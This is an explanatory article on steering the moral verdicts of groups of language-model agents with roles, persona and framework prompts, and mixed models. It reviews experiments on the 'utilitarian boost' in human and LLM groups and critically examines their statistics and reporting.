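# Steering the moral judgements of groups of AI agents with roles and prompts

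## How a group of AI agents reaches a moral verdict, and what it means to steer it

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers now combine several such models into groups whose members exchange messages before they answer. Some of the questions these groups handle are moral, such as which patient should get a scarce treatment or whether a professional may break a rule to prevent harm. The group's verdict can differ from the one each model would give alone. Whoever designs the group can try to influence the verdict by giving the models different roles or by telling them how to reason about moral questions. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether this works. There are few experiments, and most of them used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the results describe particular systems at a particular time.

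### Three agents and a patient's secret

A doctor treats a man for a serious infectious disease. The man will not tell his wife, and he forbids the doctor to tell her. May the doctor tell her anyway?

Suppose a designer puts this question to three agents, A, B and C. An *agent* is one instance of a language model that takes part in a discussion under its own instructions. All three may run on the same model and differ only in those instructions. An agent's *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions it receives before the discussion begins.

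Agent A's system prompt tells it to uphold the rules of the medical profession. This is a *role*, a function or standpoint that a prompt assigns to an agent. Agent B's prompt describes a religious, cautious 58-year-old nurse from Portugal. A role made up of personal traits, such as age, nationality, ideology or personality, is a *persona*. Agent C receives only the question and a request to discuss it. The designer could instead have made C a supervisor of the other two, or a *devil's advocate*, an agent told to argue against the prevailing view even if it would otherwise agree.

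The designer also has to choose an *interaction protocol*, the rule for who speaks when and who sees what. Under a synchronous protocol, all three agents answer at once and read each other's answers before the next round. Under a round-robin protocol, they answer one after another, so B has read A's answer and C has read both. If A opens a round-robin discussion with a firm refusal, B and C read it before giving their own views, so the same three prompts may lead to a different result than under a synchronous protocol.

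### What counts as the verdict

The agents rate disclosure to the wife from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (fully acceptable), with 4 as the neutral midpoint. The ratings in this example are invented but not unusual. In the last round of discussion, A and B give 5 and C gives 1. The designer then asks for one joint rating, and the agents settle on 4. Finally, each agent rates the case again in private, and B drops to 3.

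| Form of verdict | Ratings behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5, 5, 1 | Acceptable, by two to one |
| Average rating | 5, 5, 1 | 3.7, slightly unacceptable |
| Consensus | One joint rating of 4 | Neutral |
| Private ratings afterwards | 5, 3, 1 | Unacceptable, by two to one; average 3.0 |

A hospital that counted votes would allow disclosure, while a researcher who averaged the same ratings would report mild disapproval, because C's extreme rating affects the average but not the vote. A consensus can hide disagreement altogether, and under a rule of strict unanimity this group would have no verdict. B accepted disclosure during the discussion but rejected it in the private rating directly afterwards, so the discussion changed B's contribution to the group more than it changed B's own later judgement. Two experiments that measure different rows of this table can produce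 different results without either being wrong.

### What an intervention can change

A role or a new instruction may change the verdict, as the designer usually intends, or only the reasons given for it. For example, Agent A, told to uphold professional rules, might cite confidentiality in every message but give the same rating it would have given without the role. Anyone who read the transcript would think the role had changed the rating.

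A role or prompt may also change how readily the agents agree. Researchers measure this with the *change-of-verdict rate*, the share of dilemmas on which an agent gives up its first verdict during discussion. Two tendencies affect that rate. *Inertia* is an agent's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict, and *conformity* is its tendency to adopt verdicts that other agents have already stated. A devil's advocate could double the number of rounds a group needs to agree without changing its final verdict. Slower agreement is useful for some purposes because it gives agents more time to raise objections, but it is not a change of moral judgement.

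*Reliable steering* is a change in the intended direction, compared with the same group without the intervention, that repeats across models, dilemmas, wordings and speaking orders. Researchers have to set the direction beforehand, because almost any new prompt will change some rating. Repetition matters because a role may work on one model but fail on its successor, or work for confidentiality but not for the allocation of ventilators. It may also work only when the question asks whether an act is "acceptable", and not when it asks whether the act is "wrong". If the effect disappears when the agent with the role speaks last, it was partly due to that agent speaking first.

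A group with an assigned role should be compared with the same group without it, because discussion alone can move a verdict. The usual terms are *solo condition*, for a model judging a dilemma alone, and *group condition*, for the same model judging it in or after a discussion with other agents. For example, the agents' average willingness to break confidence might be 3.0 in the solo condition, 4.2 after discussion with no roles assigned, and 3.6 after discussion with one agent in a rule-follower's role. The role seems to have raised willingness by 0.6 when the group is compared with the solo condition, but lowered it by 0.6 when compared with the group without the role. Only the second comparison isolates the role, and only if everything else stays the same. Adding a devil's advocate as a fourth agent, for instance, changes the group's size as well as its composition. Because a language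 model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, both versions of the group also need several runs before a difference means much.

### Sacrifice, duty and outcome

Most of the experiments use *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming one person would benefit more people. The best known concerns a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path.

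Approving of the sacrifice because it saves more lives is a *utilitarian* judgement, which assesses acts by their outcomes. A *deontological* judgement assesses acts by duties and prohibitions, not only by outcomes, so a rule against killing can forbid the push however many people it would save. Psychologists apply both labels to answers, but people may give a "utilitarian" answer for reasons that have little to do with the philosophical theory.

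*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) separates personal dilemmas such as the push, where the harm is direct and emotionally charged, from impersonal ones such as the switch, where the harm passes through some mechanism. A summary of the study gives a medical example of each. A doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, and the doctor has no legal way to stop him. In the personal version the doctor poisons the patient, and in the impersonal version the doctor presses a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life. The same number of people are at risk in both versions, and the patient dies in both, so a difference between the ratings points to the manner of the harm.

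### What happens in human groups

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) reported in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* that people approve more of harming one person to benefit a larger number when they judge in small groups than when they judge alone. This increase is called a *utilitarian boost*, and researchers have since reported one in language models too. The study is also a chapter of Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), which describes the design in detail.

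In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five privately rated 16 decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Every decision broke a moral norm to benefit a greater number of people. Half came from the standard set of sacrificial dilemmas. The rest were closer to ordinary life and included failures to act. In one of these, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because the story would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Each group then discussed eight of the cases face to face, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a joint rating. Afterwards everyone rated all 16 again in private.

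The joint ratings averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 for the first private ratings of the discussed cases. In the statistical model, the estimated difference between the group stage and the first private stage was 0.369 in log-odds (p = 0.0007). Several of the experiments on language models also report their results in log-odds.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a rating *Y* and any cut-off *k* on the scale, the core of the model is

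log [ P(*Y* > *k*) / P(*Y* ≤ *k*) ] = *βG* − *κₖ*

where *G* is 1 for a group judgement and 0 for a private one, *κₖ* reflects how common ratings up to *k* are in private, and *β* is the reported coefficient. The full model also allows for differences between participants and between dilemmas. Adding *β* to the log-odds multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *β*, a multiplier known as the odds ratio. Here it is *e*^0.369, or about 1.45. Suppose that a person alone has a 40% chance of rating a decision above the midpoint. The odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplied by 1.45 they become 0.97, and 0.97 / 1.97 gives a probability of 49%. From a starting point of 5%, the same coefficient leads only to about 7%. A coefficient of zero means no difference (an odds ratio of 1), and a negative one means a fall. Without the starting point, a log-odds figure does not tell anyone how many verdicts changed.

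The boost disappeared after the discussion, when private ratings differed from the original ones by only 0.006 in log-odds. People had agreed to a joint rating that they did not keep as their own, much as agent B did in the invented example. If better arguments had persuaded them, the change should have lasted into the final stage. Keshmirian proposed instead that being in a group reduces the stress of endorsing a violation, and tested this with 70 people in 15 groups who met by video call and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. Average ratings went from 3.87 alone to 4.11 in the group and 4.01 alone afterwards. Anxiety was lower after the group stage than after the first private one.

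That support is weaker than it looks. On the stress account, acceptance should have been highest in the final private stage, when anxiety was lowest, but it did not rise further. The stages also came in a fixed order, so people may have grown used to the material. The drop in ratings from the group stage to the final stage was not statistically significant in the second experiment, so the evidence that the boost vanishes comes mostly from the first. The second experiment reused eight dilemmas from the first, chosen by the size of their effects there, so it is weak evidence about dilemmas in general. The thesis also prints some identical test statistics for the two experiments, in one case with a p-value that does not fit, so the averages are a more reliable guide to the second experiment's results.

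A deeper difficulty is that the dilemmas themselves make a group's verdict ambiguous. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2025) points out that a trolley problem sets the utilitarian answer against the deontological one, so endorsing the first means rejecting the second. A group that approves of pushing one person to their death to save five may care more about the five lives, care less about the rule against killing, or just be readier to act.

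The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng (2025) describe in *Beyond Trolleyology*, separates these possibilities by presenting each dilemma in four variants. The benefits of an action are either greater or smaller than its harms, and a norm either forbids the action or demands it. In the doctor's case, disclosure might protect the wife from a grave illness or from a trivial one, and the rules might prohibit disclosure or require it. Sensitivity to consequences (C) is how far answers follow the change in benefits, and sensitivity to norms (N) is how far they follow the change of norm. The preference for inaction (I) is a leaning towards doing nothing in all four variants.

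Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, applied this model to people deciding alone and in groups. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but the researchers found no difference in sensitivity to norms or in aversion to action. This is evidence against the view that groups care less about moral norms, and it fits poorly with the idea that being in a group changes judgements by making violations easier to bear. The result depends on the model's separation of the three quantities, which is contested. Baron and Skovgaard-Olsen published a critique, and Gawronski and his co-authors (2026) replied in the journal *Cognition*.

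Two preregistered studies in Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* did not find the boost. People judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again, rating how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options each were. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals did, and the evidence went against a specific shift towards the utilitarian one. Participants in the earlier experiments had rated only the norm-breaking decision, so a group that had become more lenient about everything would have produced the same rise. Leniency alone would not explain the greater sensitivity to consequences that Rokosz and colleagues found, so the human evidence remains divided on what changes in a group. Germar also found that later private judgements changed, whereas Keshmirian had found that they did not.

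The studies also differ on which members sway a group. In Keshmirian's first experiment, the odds of a higher joint rating were about five times as great when most members had leaned towards acceptance beforehand, and Germar also found that groups moved towards their majority. *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues, 2020) found no significant influence of the majority on how utilitarian a group became. In its data, disagreement among members had its effect through the influence of minorities.

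## Copies of one model discussing whether to sacrifice one person for many

Testing how a role affects a group requires a comparison group whose members have no roles. Keshmirian and colleagues built such groups, each made of copies of a single language model, and had them discuss sacrificial dilemmas. Each agent's system prompt contained only its name. The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The study came out in July 2025, and a revised version, with some changed figures and explanations, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

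### Six rounds and a private rating

In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Their prompt gave them the goal of reaching a consensus on the rating, included the conversation so far, and invited them to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Every message ended with a rating. After the last round, each agent wrote one more argument and gave a final rating, which the prompt described as private. Each trial ran three times.

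The July version includes a complete discussion between two agents about a wartime dilemma. A doctor who performs deadly experiments on people orders a parent to hand over one of two children, and will take both if the parent refuses. The agents rate the decision to choose one child.

| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Round 4 | 5 | 6 |
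| Round 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Round 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private rating | 7 | 6 |

The agents spoke in turn, so Agent 2 had already read Agent 1's rating of 2 when it answered with 3. Each new rating in the discussion matched the previous one or exceeded it by one point. In the second round Agent 2 called the choice an act of "moral resilience", and both agents kept repeating that phrase while adding few new arguments. Simple conformity would have left the pair at 2 or 3, but they ended well above both. This single published example shows that two copies of a model can talk each other into a verdict that neither held at the start, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

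### The size of the shift

Across all dilemmas, models and group sizes, Keshmirian and colleagues estimated that ratings were 0.31 log-odds higher in groups. In the conference poster, the estimate is 0.635 for personal dilemmas, where the harm is direct (0.594 in the July version), and −0.023 for impersonal dilemmas, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall figure is almost exactly the average of these two estimates, so it describes neither kind of dilemma well.

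If a model judging alone has a 50% chance of rating a personal dilemma above a given point on the scale, a coefficient of 0.635 raises that chance to about 65% (odds of about 1.89 to 1). The July figure gives 64%, so the revision makes no practical difference.

The models usually started lower than that. In the July version, solo averages on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral point of 4. The same coefficient raises a starting chance of 20% to only 32%. Some of the shift may therefore be from strong to milder disapproval.

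The models also differed a good deal from one another. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to each model's estimate.

| Model | Group minus solo, in log-odds | A 50% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 69% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 64% |

Keshmirian and colleagues state in the conference abstract that all six models showed the boost on personal dilemmas. However, GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three or more, with no significant rise in pairs. Larger groups did not generally have a larger effect. Across the six models, the poster's estimate of the effect is 0.736 for pairs and 0.554 for triads, and the July analysis found no reliable difference between them.

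Most of the estimates in the table exceed the pooled 0.635, probably because the pooled regression has no term for the model that produced each rating. It therefore treats differences between models as random variation, which tends to pull a log-odds coefficient towards zero. The regression also has no term for the conversation, even though two agents that have read the same transcript do not give independent ratings, so the reported standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

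Keshmirian and colleagues also tested other sets of dilemmas in the July version. On cases drawn from historical events, groups were more accepting of both killing and lesser harms, with a combined estimate of 2.12 (although the printed standard error and test statistic do not match). Results were much less uniform on a set that contrasts harmful acts with harmful omissions. Groups of Qwen3 and QwQ became more accepting of harmful acts, by 1.59 each, while groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting, by 1.23. For harmful omissions, groups of Qwen2.5 became more accepting, by 0.85, while groups of Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 became less accepting, by 1.05 and 1.92 respectively. The statistics for Qwen3 and QwQ on harmful acts are identical in every digit, which may be a copying error. Even without those two rows, the direction of the shift depends on the model and the kind of case. A designer who knew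 only the results for personal dilemmas would wrongly expect GPT-4.1 groups to be more accepting of harmful omissions.

### What the human raters checked

A model could give the act a high rating but argue against it, so the researchers checked whether the ratings matched the arguments. They recruited 112 people in the United States to read about 1% of the models' arguments. Two people read each argument and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far it supported a utilitarian approach. For the 134 arguments in the analysis, their average ratings correlated with the models' own scores at *r* = 0.58.

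The scores are therefore somewhat related to the text, but a correlation of that size means the two sets of ratings share only about a third of their variation. For personal dilemmas, where the boost appears, the correlation was 0.53, based on 42 arguments. On the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues describe the result as moderately strong alignment with human moral intuitions. That goes further than the test allows, because participants rated what kind of argument they were reading, not whether they agreed with it or whether the act was right. The correlation also combines solo and group arguments, so it does not show that people would see the same rise between the two conditions.

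### The search for a cause

The researchers used two instruments from psychology to look for causes. The first, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures agreement with general moral statements and separates two attitudes that sacrificial dilemmas tend to mix. *Instrumental harm* is willingness to accept harming some people for the greater good, and *impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone, including strangers. In *Instrumental Harm and Impartial Beneficence Distinctively Frame Cognitive Representations*, Zoh, Yu and colleagues treat these as two dimensions along which people's utilitarian tendencies differ. For example, someone may give most of their income to strangers abroad but refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save others.

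In 2024, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues tested 15 models judging alone for *The Greatest Good Benchmark* and found that most favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. A group could become more willing to sacrifice one person because its agents care more equally about everybody or because they object less to causing harm. The difference matters to a designer because many people would welcome the first change and worry about the second.

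The text and table in the July version disagree, so it is unclear which of the two occurred. In the text, Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial beneficence rose in groups across the models. In their table, it fell in five of the six models, by as much as 5.36 for Llama 3.3, while instrumental harm rose in five of the six, by between 1.43 and 3.35. Swapping the column headings would make the table agree with the text and reverse the conclusion it supports. The conference abstract still lists enhanced impartiality among the changes.

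The second instrument was the CNI model, which uses four variants of each dilemma. Pooled over all models, the July analysis found a significant rise in only one variant, where acting brings the better outcome and also respects the norm (0.328, *p* = 0.045). The researchers took this as a sign of greater sensitivity to consequences, as Rokosz and colleagues had found in human groups. But in this variant, concern for the outcome, respect for the norm and readiness to act would all lead to the same answer, so the rise cannot show which of them became more important. It also cannot explain the groups' acceptance of norm-breaking acts, which the personal dilemmas measure.

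Individual models had profiles of their own, and the descriptions changed between the two versions.

| Model | July 2025 version | Conference poster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly follows rules, but breaks them when the gain is high | Impartial and more focused on outcomes |
| QwQ | Favours the best outcome, by action or by omission | Readier to act when action brings benefits |
| Qwen3 | Generally willing to violate norms | Readier to act when action brings benefits |
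| Llama 3.3 | Favours the best outcome in most cases, whatever the norm | Much the same |

The poster also describes Gemma 3 as utilitarian only when an action stays within moral norms. Yet Gemma 3 had the largest boost on the personal dilemmas, where the action always breaks a moral norm. Either the description is wrong or the two sets of dilemmas measure different things in this model. Because the descriptions are so unstable, the causes of the boost remain unsettled.

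Changes in the agents' language are suggestive but just as hard to interpret. A program that labels emotions in text classed 39% of solo arguments as disgust and 37% as neutral, compared with 19% and 51% of group arguments. This shift resembles the stress account of human groups. A second program labelled 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as approval. However, agents in the printed discussion often begin by saying they appreciate the other's contribution, so some of that approval may be for the other agent rather than the sacrifice.

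General leniency, which Germar found in human groups, is also possible because the language models, like those groups, rated only the norm-breaking decision. The researchers also used non-moral scenarios as a baseline, which can reveal a general drift towards high ratings but not leniency confined to moral questions.

The group condition also contains far more text than the solo condition, and a model might change its verdict simply by thinking for longer. To control for this, a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. The poster gives no result for this control, and a secondary summary of Keshmirian and colleagues reports no significant boost from it but gives no figures, so the finding needs better evidence. Even if it holds, the boost in groups may depend on the prompt's instruction to reach consensus as well as on the presence of other agents.

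Unlike the people in Keshmirian's first human experiment, the agents kept their higher ratings when they rated privately after the discussion. This difference means less than it seems to, because the agents still had the whole transcript in their prompts. Without it, each agent would be the same as the solo model, since a discussion does not change the model's parameters. People who return to private judgement remember the discussion but do not have to reread it before they answer.

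### Five different models and a driverless car

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 such dilemmas to five agents, each running on a different model from the Grok, Qwen, Llama, GPT and DeepSeek families. The agents first voted independently for one of two outcomes. When they disagreed, they read each other's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds, in a random speaking order. They agreed from the start on 364 dilemmas and reached unanimity on 947.

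For each attribute, such as the number of people or their age, the researchers estimated how much it changed the probability that a model would spare a group. A value of 0 means the attribute makes no difference, and 1 means it always determines which group is spared. Llama's preference for saving more lives rose from 0.39 before discussion to 0.91 after it, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 0.73 to 0.91. Grok's began at 0.92 and hardly changed. The preference for humans over animals also became nearly absolute, rising from 0.14 to 0.95 in Llama.

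Discussion also shifted these verdicts towards saving the greater number. This need not contradict the null result for impersonal dilemmas, although a car's choice of victims is also impersonal. A car that spares the larger group often breaks no rule, and somebody dies either way, so a stronger preference for saving more people in that setting is not the same as a greater willingness to harm one person for the sake of others. The groups also consisted of different models choosing between two options, rather than copies of one model giving ratings.

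The process also looks different. An agent whose first vote put it in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote, after adjustment for model, dilemma type and argument length. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 10.1% for Grok to 34.4% for Qwen, and nearly all of Qwen's changes were towards the majority. This is conformity, which requires initial disagreement. The two copies in the wartime example started one point apart, and both their ratings rose.

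Todorov and colleagues conclude that discussion made the verdicts less like human ones. Averaged over nine attributes, the distance from human preferences grew from 0.209 for the pooled first votes to 0.315 for the collective decisions. Part of this increase comes from how the votes were combined. If four of five agents always prefer to save the human over the dog, the pooled votes show a strong but incomplete preference, while a majority decision would save the human every time, even without discussion. Comparing each agent's own votes before and after the debate avoids this problem. By this measure, Qwen's distance rose from 0.111 to 0.320, Llama's fell by 0.065, and the other three changed by less than 0.04. The average increase was 0.036, about a third of the 0.106 increase from pooled votes to collective decisions.

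The largest distance from the human preferences, 0.995 after discussion, may reflect an error in how the researchers coded the attribute. It concerns whether the people on the road are obeying the law. Taken literally, the result means that the group strongly preferred to spare people who were crossing illegally, which is the opposite of the human preference. The human figures also come from people who decided alone. If people had discussed the same dilemmas in groups of five, their verdicts might have moved away from those figures too.

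## Telling agents to reason from duties or from outcomes

In the main experiment the agents had no roles, and discussion alone made them more willing to accept direct harm. Keshmirian and colleagues then tested whether instructions about moral reasoning could change this effect. They told some agents to reason deontologically (D), some as utilitarians (U) and some neutrally, and put them in pairs. These instructions prescribe a way of reasoning but not a verdict. An agent that reasons from duties may still approve of a sacrifice, for example if it decides that a doctor's duty to protect the public outweighs the duty not to kill a patient.

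The conference poster reports results for two kinds of pair. In DD pairs, both agents had the deontological instruction. In mixed pairs, one had the deontological instruction and the other the utilitarian one, in either order (UD or DU).

### Two deontologists, or one of each

For each kind of pair, the researchers compared the ratings in the first round with those at what they call the joint stage.

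| Pair | Change from first round to joint stage | *p* | If the unit is log-odds, a 50% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | +0.377 | 0.010 | 59% |
| UD or DU | −0.323 | < 0.0001 | 42% |

Pairs in which both agents reasoned from duties became more accepting of the harm as they talked, while pairs that included a utilitarian became less accepting, which is probably the reverse of what a designer would have guessed.

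The poster does not give a unit for these figures. They are probably in log-odds, since the main results come from a regression with log-odds coefficients. If they are instead points on the seven-point scale, each change is about a third of a point. The shifts are modest in either case.

If the *p*-values come from ordinary two-sided tests, they imply a 95% confidence interval for DD pairs of roughly 0.09 to 0.66 log-odds, which would move a 50% chance to between 52% and 66%. The estimate for mixed pairs is more precise, with an interval no wider than −0.49 to −0.16, which would move a 50% chance to between 38% and 46%.

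It is also unclear whether "joint" refers to one agreed rating, as in Keshmirian's human groups, or to the agents' separate ratings. If the joint stage is part of the discussion, the two figures do not show whether the agents kept their new ratings afterwards.

If the agents spoke in turn, as in the main experiment, the second agent had read the first one's rating before giving its own, so the first-round ratings already reflect some of the influence. The researchers also combined UD with DU, so it remains unclear whether the fall depends on which agent speaks first.

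### Where the ratings end

Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that prompting agents to use different moral frameworks is a promising way to undo the utilitarian boost. The boost is a difference between group and solo ratings, so to undo it, a mixed pair would have to finish closer to the solo rating than a pair without framework instructions does. A change from the first round cannot show this, because the instructions may already have altered the first-round ratings.

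The invented ratings below show how much the result depends on the starting point. In both scenarios, ratings from DD pairs rise by 0.4 points and those from mixed pairs fall by 0.3.

| Pair | Instructions hardly affect the first rating | Instructions strongly affect the first rating |
|---|---|---|
| No framework instruction | 3.0 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 3.5 |
| DD | 2.9 → 3.3 | 1.6 → 2.0 |
| UD or DU | 3.1 → 2.8 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

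If the instructions hardly affect the first rating, the mixed pair ends with the lowest rating and the researchers' conclusion holds. If they affect it strongly, the mixed pair ends with the highest rating, above even the pair without instructions, and the DD pair is by far the least willing to accept harm. In that case, a designer who chose the mixed pair because its ratings fell would have made the agents more willing to accept harm.

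The second scenario seems more likely, since an agent with a utilitarian instruction should approve of more sacrifices from the start. But the poster gives no first-round averages for either kind of pair, so this is a guess. It also doesn't identify the models or dilemmas behind the two results. The type of dilemma matters because the original boost appeared only in personal dilemmas.

The fall in the mixed pairs' average still suggests that the utilitarian agents probably moved further during discussion than the deontological ones, unless both became stricter. If a utilitarian agent starts at 6.8 and a deontological one at 1.6, their average is 4.2, and it stays there if they move towards each other by equal amounts. It falls to 3.9 if, for example, the utilitarian drops to 5.0 and the deontologist rises only to 2.8.

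One plausible reason is that the utilitarian agent had to argue against the model's own tendency. On personal dilemmas, all six models in the main experiment gave average solo ratings below the neutral midpoint. A utilitarian instruction pushes against that tendency, so it may be easier to abandon than a deontological instruction, which reinforces it. In a model that approved of most sacrifices when alone, the deontologist might give way instead.

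### Why two deontologists might become more accepting

The rating scale could explain part of the rise in DD pairs. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of changing its rating by a point at random. If it starts at 4, upward and downward changes cancel out over many runs. If it starts at 1, it can only go up, so its average rises to 1.2 without any new argument. Converting the ratings to log-odds doesn't fix this and can make a small change look larger.

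The instructions may also lose their effect as the transcript grows, because the opening instruction makes up a smaller part of the text each agent reads. An agent's ratings may then drift back towards those it would have given without the instruction. A DD pair would start below that level and rise, while a mixed pair would start above it and fall. This would explain both published results without any special benefit from diversity.

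A third explanation is that duties can conflict, and the instruction to reason from them does not rank them. In the case of the patient who plans to infect others, two agents might begin with the prohibition on killing and later give more weight to the duty to protect potential victims. Their ratings would rise even though both were still following their instructions. A specific rule, such as "never approve of killing a patient", would leave less room for this shift than the name of a moral theory, though Keshmirian and colleagues do not compare the two on the poster.

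Pairs of two utilitarians (UU) would help to separate these explanations. They should become more accepting, as DD pairs did, if the boost occurs because agents share a framework, and less accepting if instructions wear off. The scale would also make a fall more likely, since an agent that starts at 7 cannot go higher. Neutral pairs would show how far ratings rise when neither agent argues from a particular theory, a comparison needed to test the claim about undoing the boost. The poster has no figures for either kind of pair.

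Their absence also makes the DD result harder to assess. Three instructions allow six kinds of pair, ignoring order. If the researchers tested all six and reported only the two clearest patterns, a standard correction for multiple tests would multiply each *p*-value by six. The DD result's *p*-value would then be 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, unless the printed value already includes a correction. The result for mixed pairs would remain significant.

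### Mixing models instead of instructions

A designer can also make a group more diverse by running its agents on different models. The researchers tested this too, and this time they compared groups with solo judgements, which is closer to a test of the claim about undoing the boost.

| Models in the pair | Group minus solo, in log-odds | A 50% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | +0.29 | 57% |
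| Different | −0.30 | 43% |
| Different sizes | +1.40 (direction disputed) | 80%, if the sign means a rise |

Pairs of identical models became more accepting of harm than the models were alone, and pairs of different models became less accepting. The two kinds of pair differed by 0.59 log-odds. Taken at face value, mixing models reversed the increase rather than just weakening it.

However, the result may simply reflect which model's view prevailed. In the main experiment's first published version, GPT-4.1's average solo rating on personal dilemmas was 2.66 and QwQ's was 3.56. If the two models discussed a case and QwQ adopted GPT-4.1's view, their joint average would fall from 3.11 to 2.66. That would count as a fall below the solo level, even though QwQ had only adopted the stricter model's view. If GPT-4.1 adopted QwQ's view instead, the average would rise. The effect of mixing could therefore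 depend on which models a designer combines, and the poster does not identify the combinations.

The estimate for identical pairs, 0.29, is much smaller than the 0.736 that the poster gives for pairs on personal dilemmas, and close to the 0.31 for all dilemmas together. The test of mixing may therefore have combined personal and impersonal dilemmas, or used only some of the models. A secondary summary of Keshmirian and colleagues gives two copies of GPT-4.1 as an example of an identical pair that amplifies the boost, but according to the poster, GPT-4.1 showed no boost in pairs.

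Other experiments give reason to doubt that diversity lowers utilitarian judgements in general. In the driverless-car dilemmas of Todorov and colleagues, discussion among five different models strengthened the preference for saving the larger number in at least two of them. This suggests that a mixed group can move in either direction, depending on the question and on most members' initial judgements.

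The third row of the table, for pairs of models of different sizes, is more puzzling. The poster's heading is "Group vs. Solo Contrasts", so a positive number should mean higher ratings in groups. The row's +1.40 would then be a very large boost, greater than that of any model except Gemma 3 in the main results on personal dilemmas. But the secondary summary describes it as a reversal towards deontology. That requires the sign to mean the opposite of what it means for identical models in the same table, where the summary describes +0.29 as a rise.

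At least one of the three numbers in that row is also wrong. The test statistic should equal the estimate divided by its standard error, but 1.40 divided by 0.17 is about 8.2, and the poster lists 9.28. In the conference abstract, Keshmirian and colleagues mention compositions of agents that "enhance or mitigate the effect", which fits either interpretation. The direction of the result for models of different sizes is too unclear for a designer to rely on.

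Mixing different models seems to change how a group behaves. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed and voted on rules for legal dilemmas about AI. The study did not measure the direction of the groups' moral judgements, but it did track how often agents changed their vote from one round to the next. They did so 72% of the time in groups of ten different models, compared with 43% in groups of five copies of one model. This difference cannot be attributed to mixing models alone, because the mixed groups were also larger, and an agent choosing at random would change its vote more often with ten proposals than with five.

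### One model criticising itself

If longer reflection alone causes the boost, the boost should also appear in self-debate, the control in which Keshmirian and colleagues had a single model criticise and revise its own reasoning.

The secondary summary states in one place that self-debate "eliminates" the boost and in another that there was "no significant boost". The second claim is weaker. For example, a rise of 0.30 log-odds with a standard error of 0.20 would not be statistically significant, but it would be compatible with a true effect as large as the 0.635 found for personal dilemmas. Showing that self-debate works differently from discussion would require comparing the two directly, and neither the poster nor the summary gives the figures for this.

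Self-debate also differs from group discussion in its task, not only in the number of agents. Two copies of one model whose system prompts contain only a name are in effect one model writing both sides of a conversation. The agents in the group were told to reach consensus, while a model in self-debate is told to find faults. If the boost disappears in self-debate, the reason may be the critical task rather than the absence of another agent.

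A closer control would keep the group's prompts and transcript format but tell the model that it had written all the earlier messages itself. Because the text would stay the same, this would show whether the ratings rise only when the messages are labelled as coming from another agent. The result would affect how a designer avoids the boost in ratings. If the critical task is what helps, the designer can keep the group and change its instructions.

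### Choosing one framework or several

Suppose a hospital uses two agents to advise on cases like that of the patient who plans to infect others, and doesn't want them to approve of killing him. It could give both agents a deontological instruction. The DD result suggests that they may become more accepting of the killing after their first ratings, so testing only those ratings would overstate how well the instruction works. This is no reason to drop the shared framework, because a DD pair may still end up much less accepting than any other pair.

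If the hospital instead gives one agent a utilitarian instruction, that agent will argue for the verdict the hospital wants to avoid. The plan works only if the utilitarian agent concedes more than its partner. On average this seems to have happened in the experiment, but the utilitarian agent may still have prevailed in some dilemmas. The hospital would have to check the final ratings for individual dilemmas, especially those in which approval would be dangerous.

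The evidence on frameworks also comes only from pairs, which have no majority when they disagree. In a mixed group of three, the hospital would have to choose whether deontologists or utilitarians were the majority. In the five-model groups that Todorov and colleagues studied, agents in the initial minority were far more likely to change their votes. If agents with different frameworks do the same, the choice of majority could matter more than mixing the frameworks.

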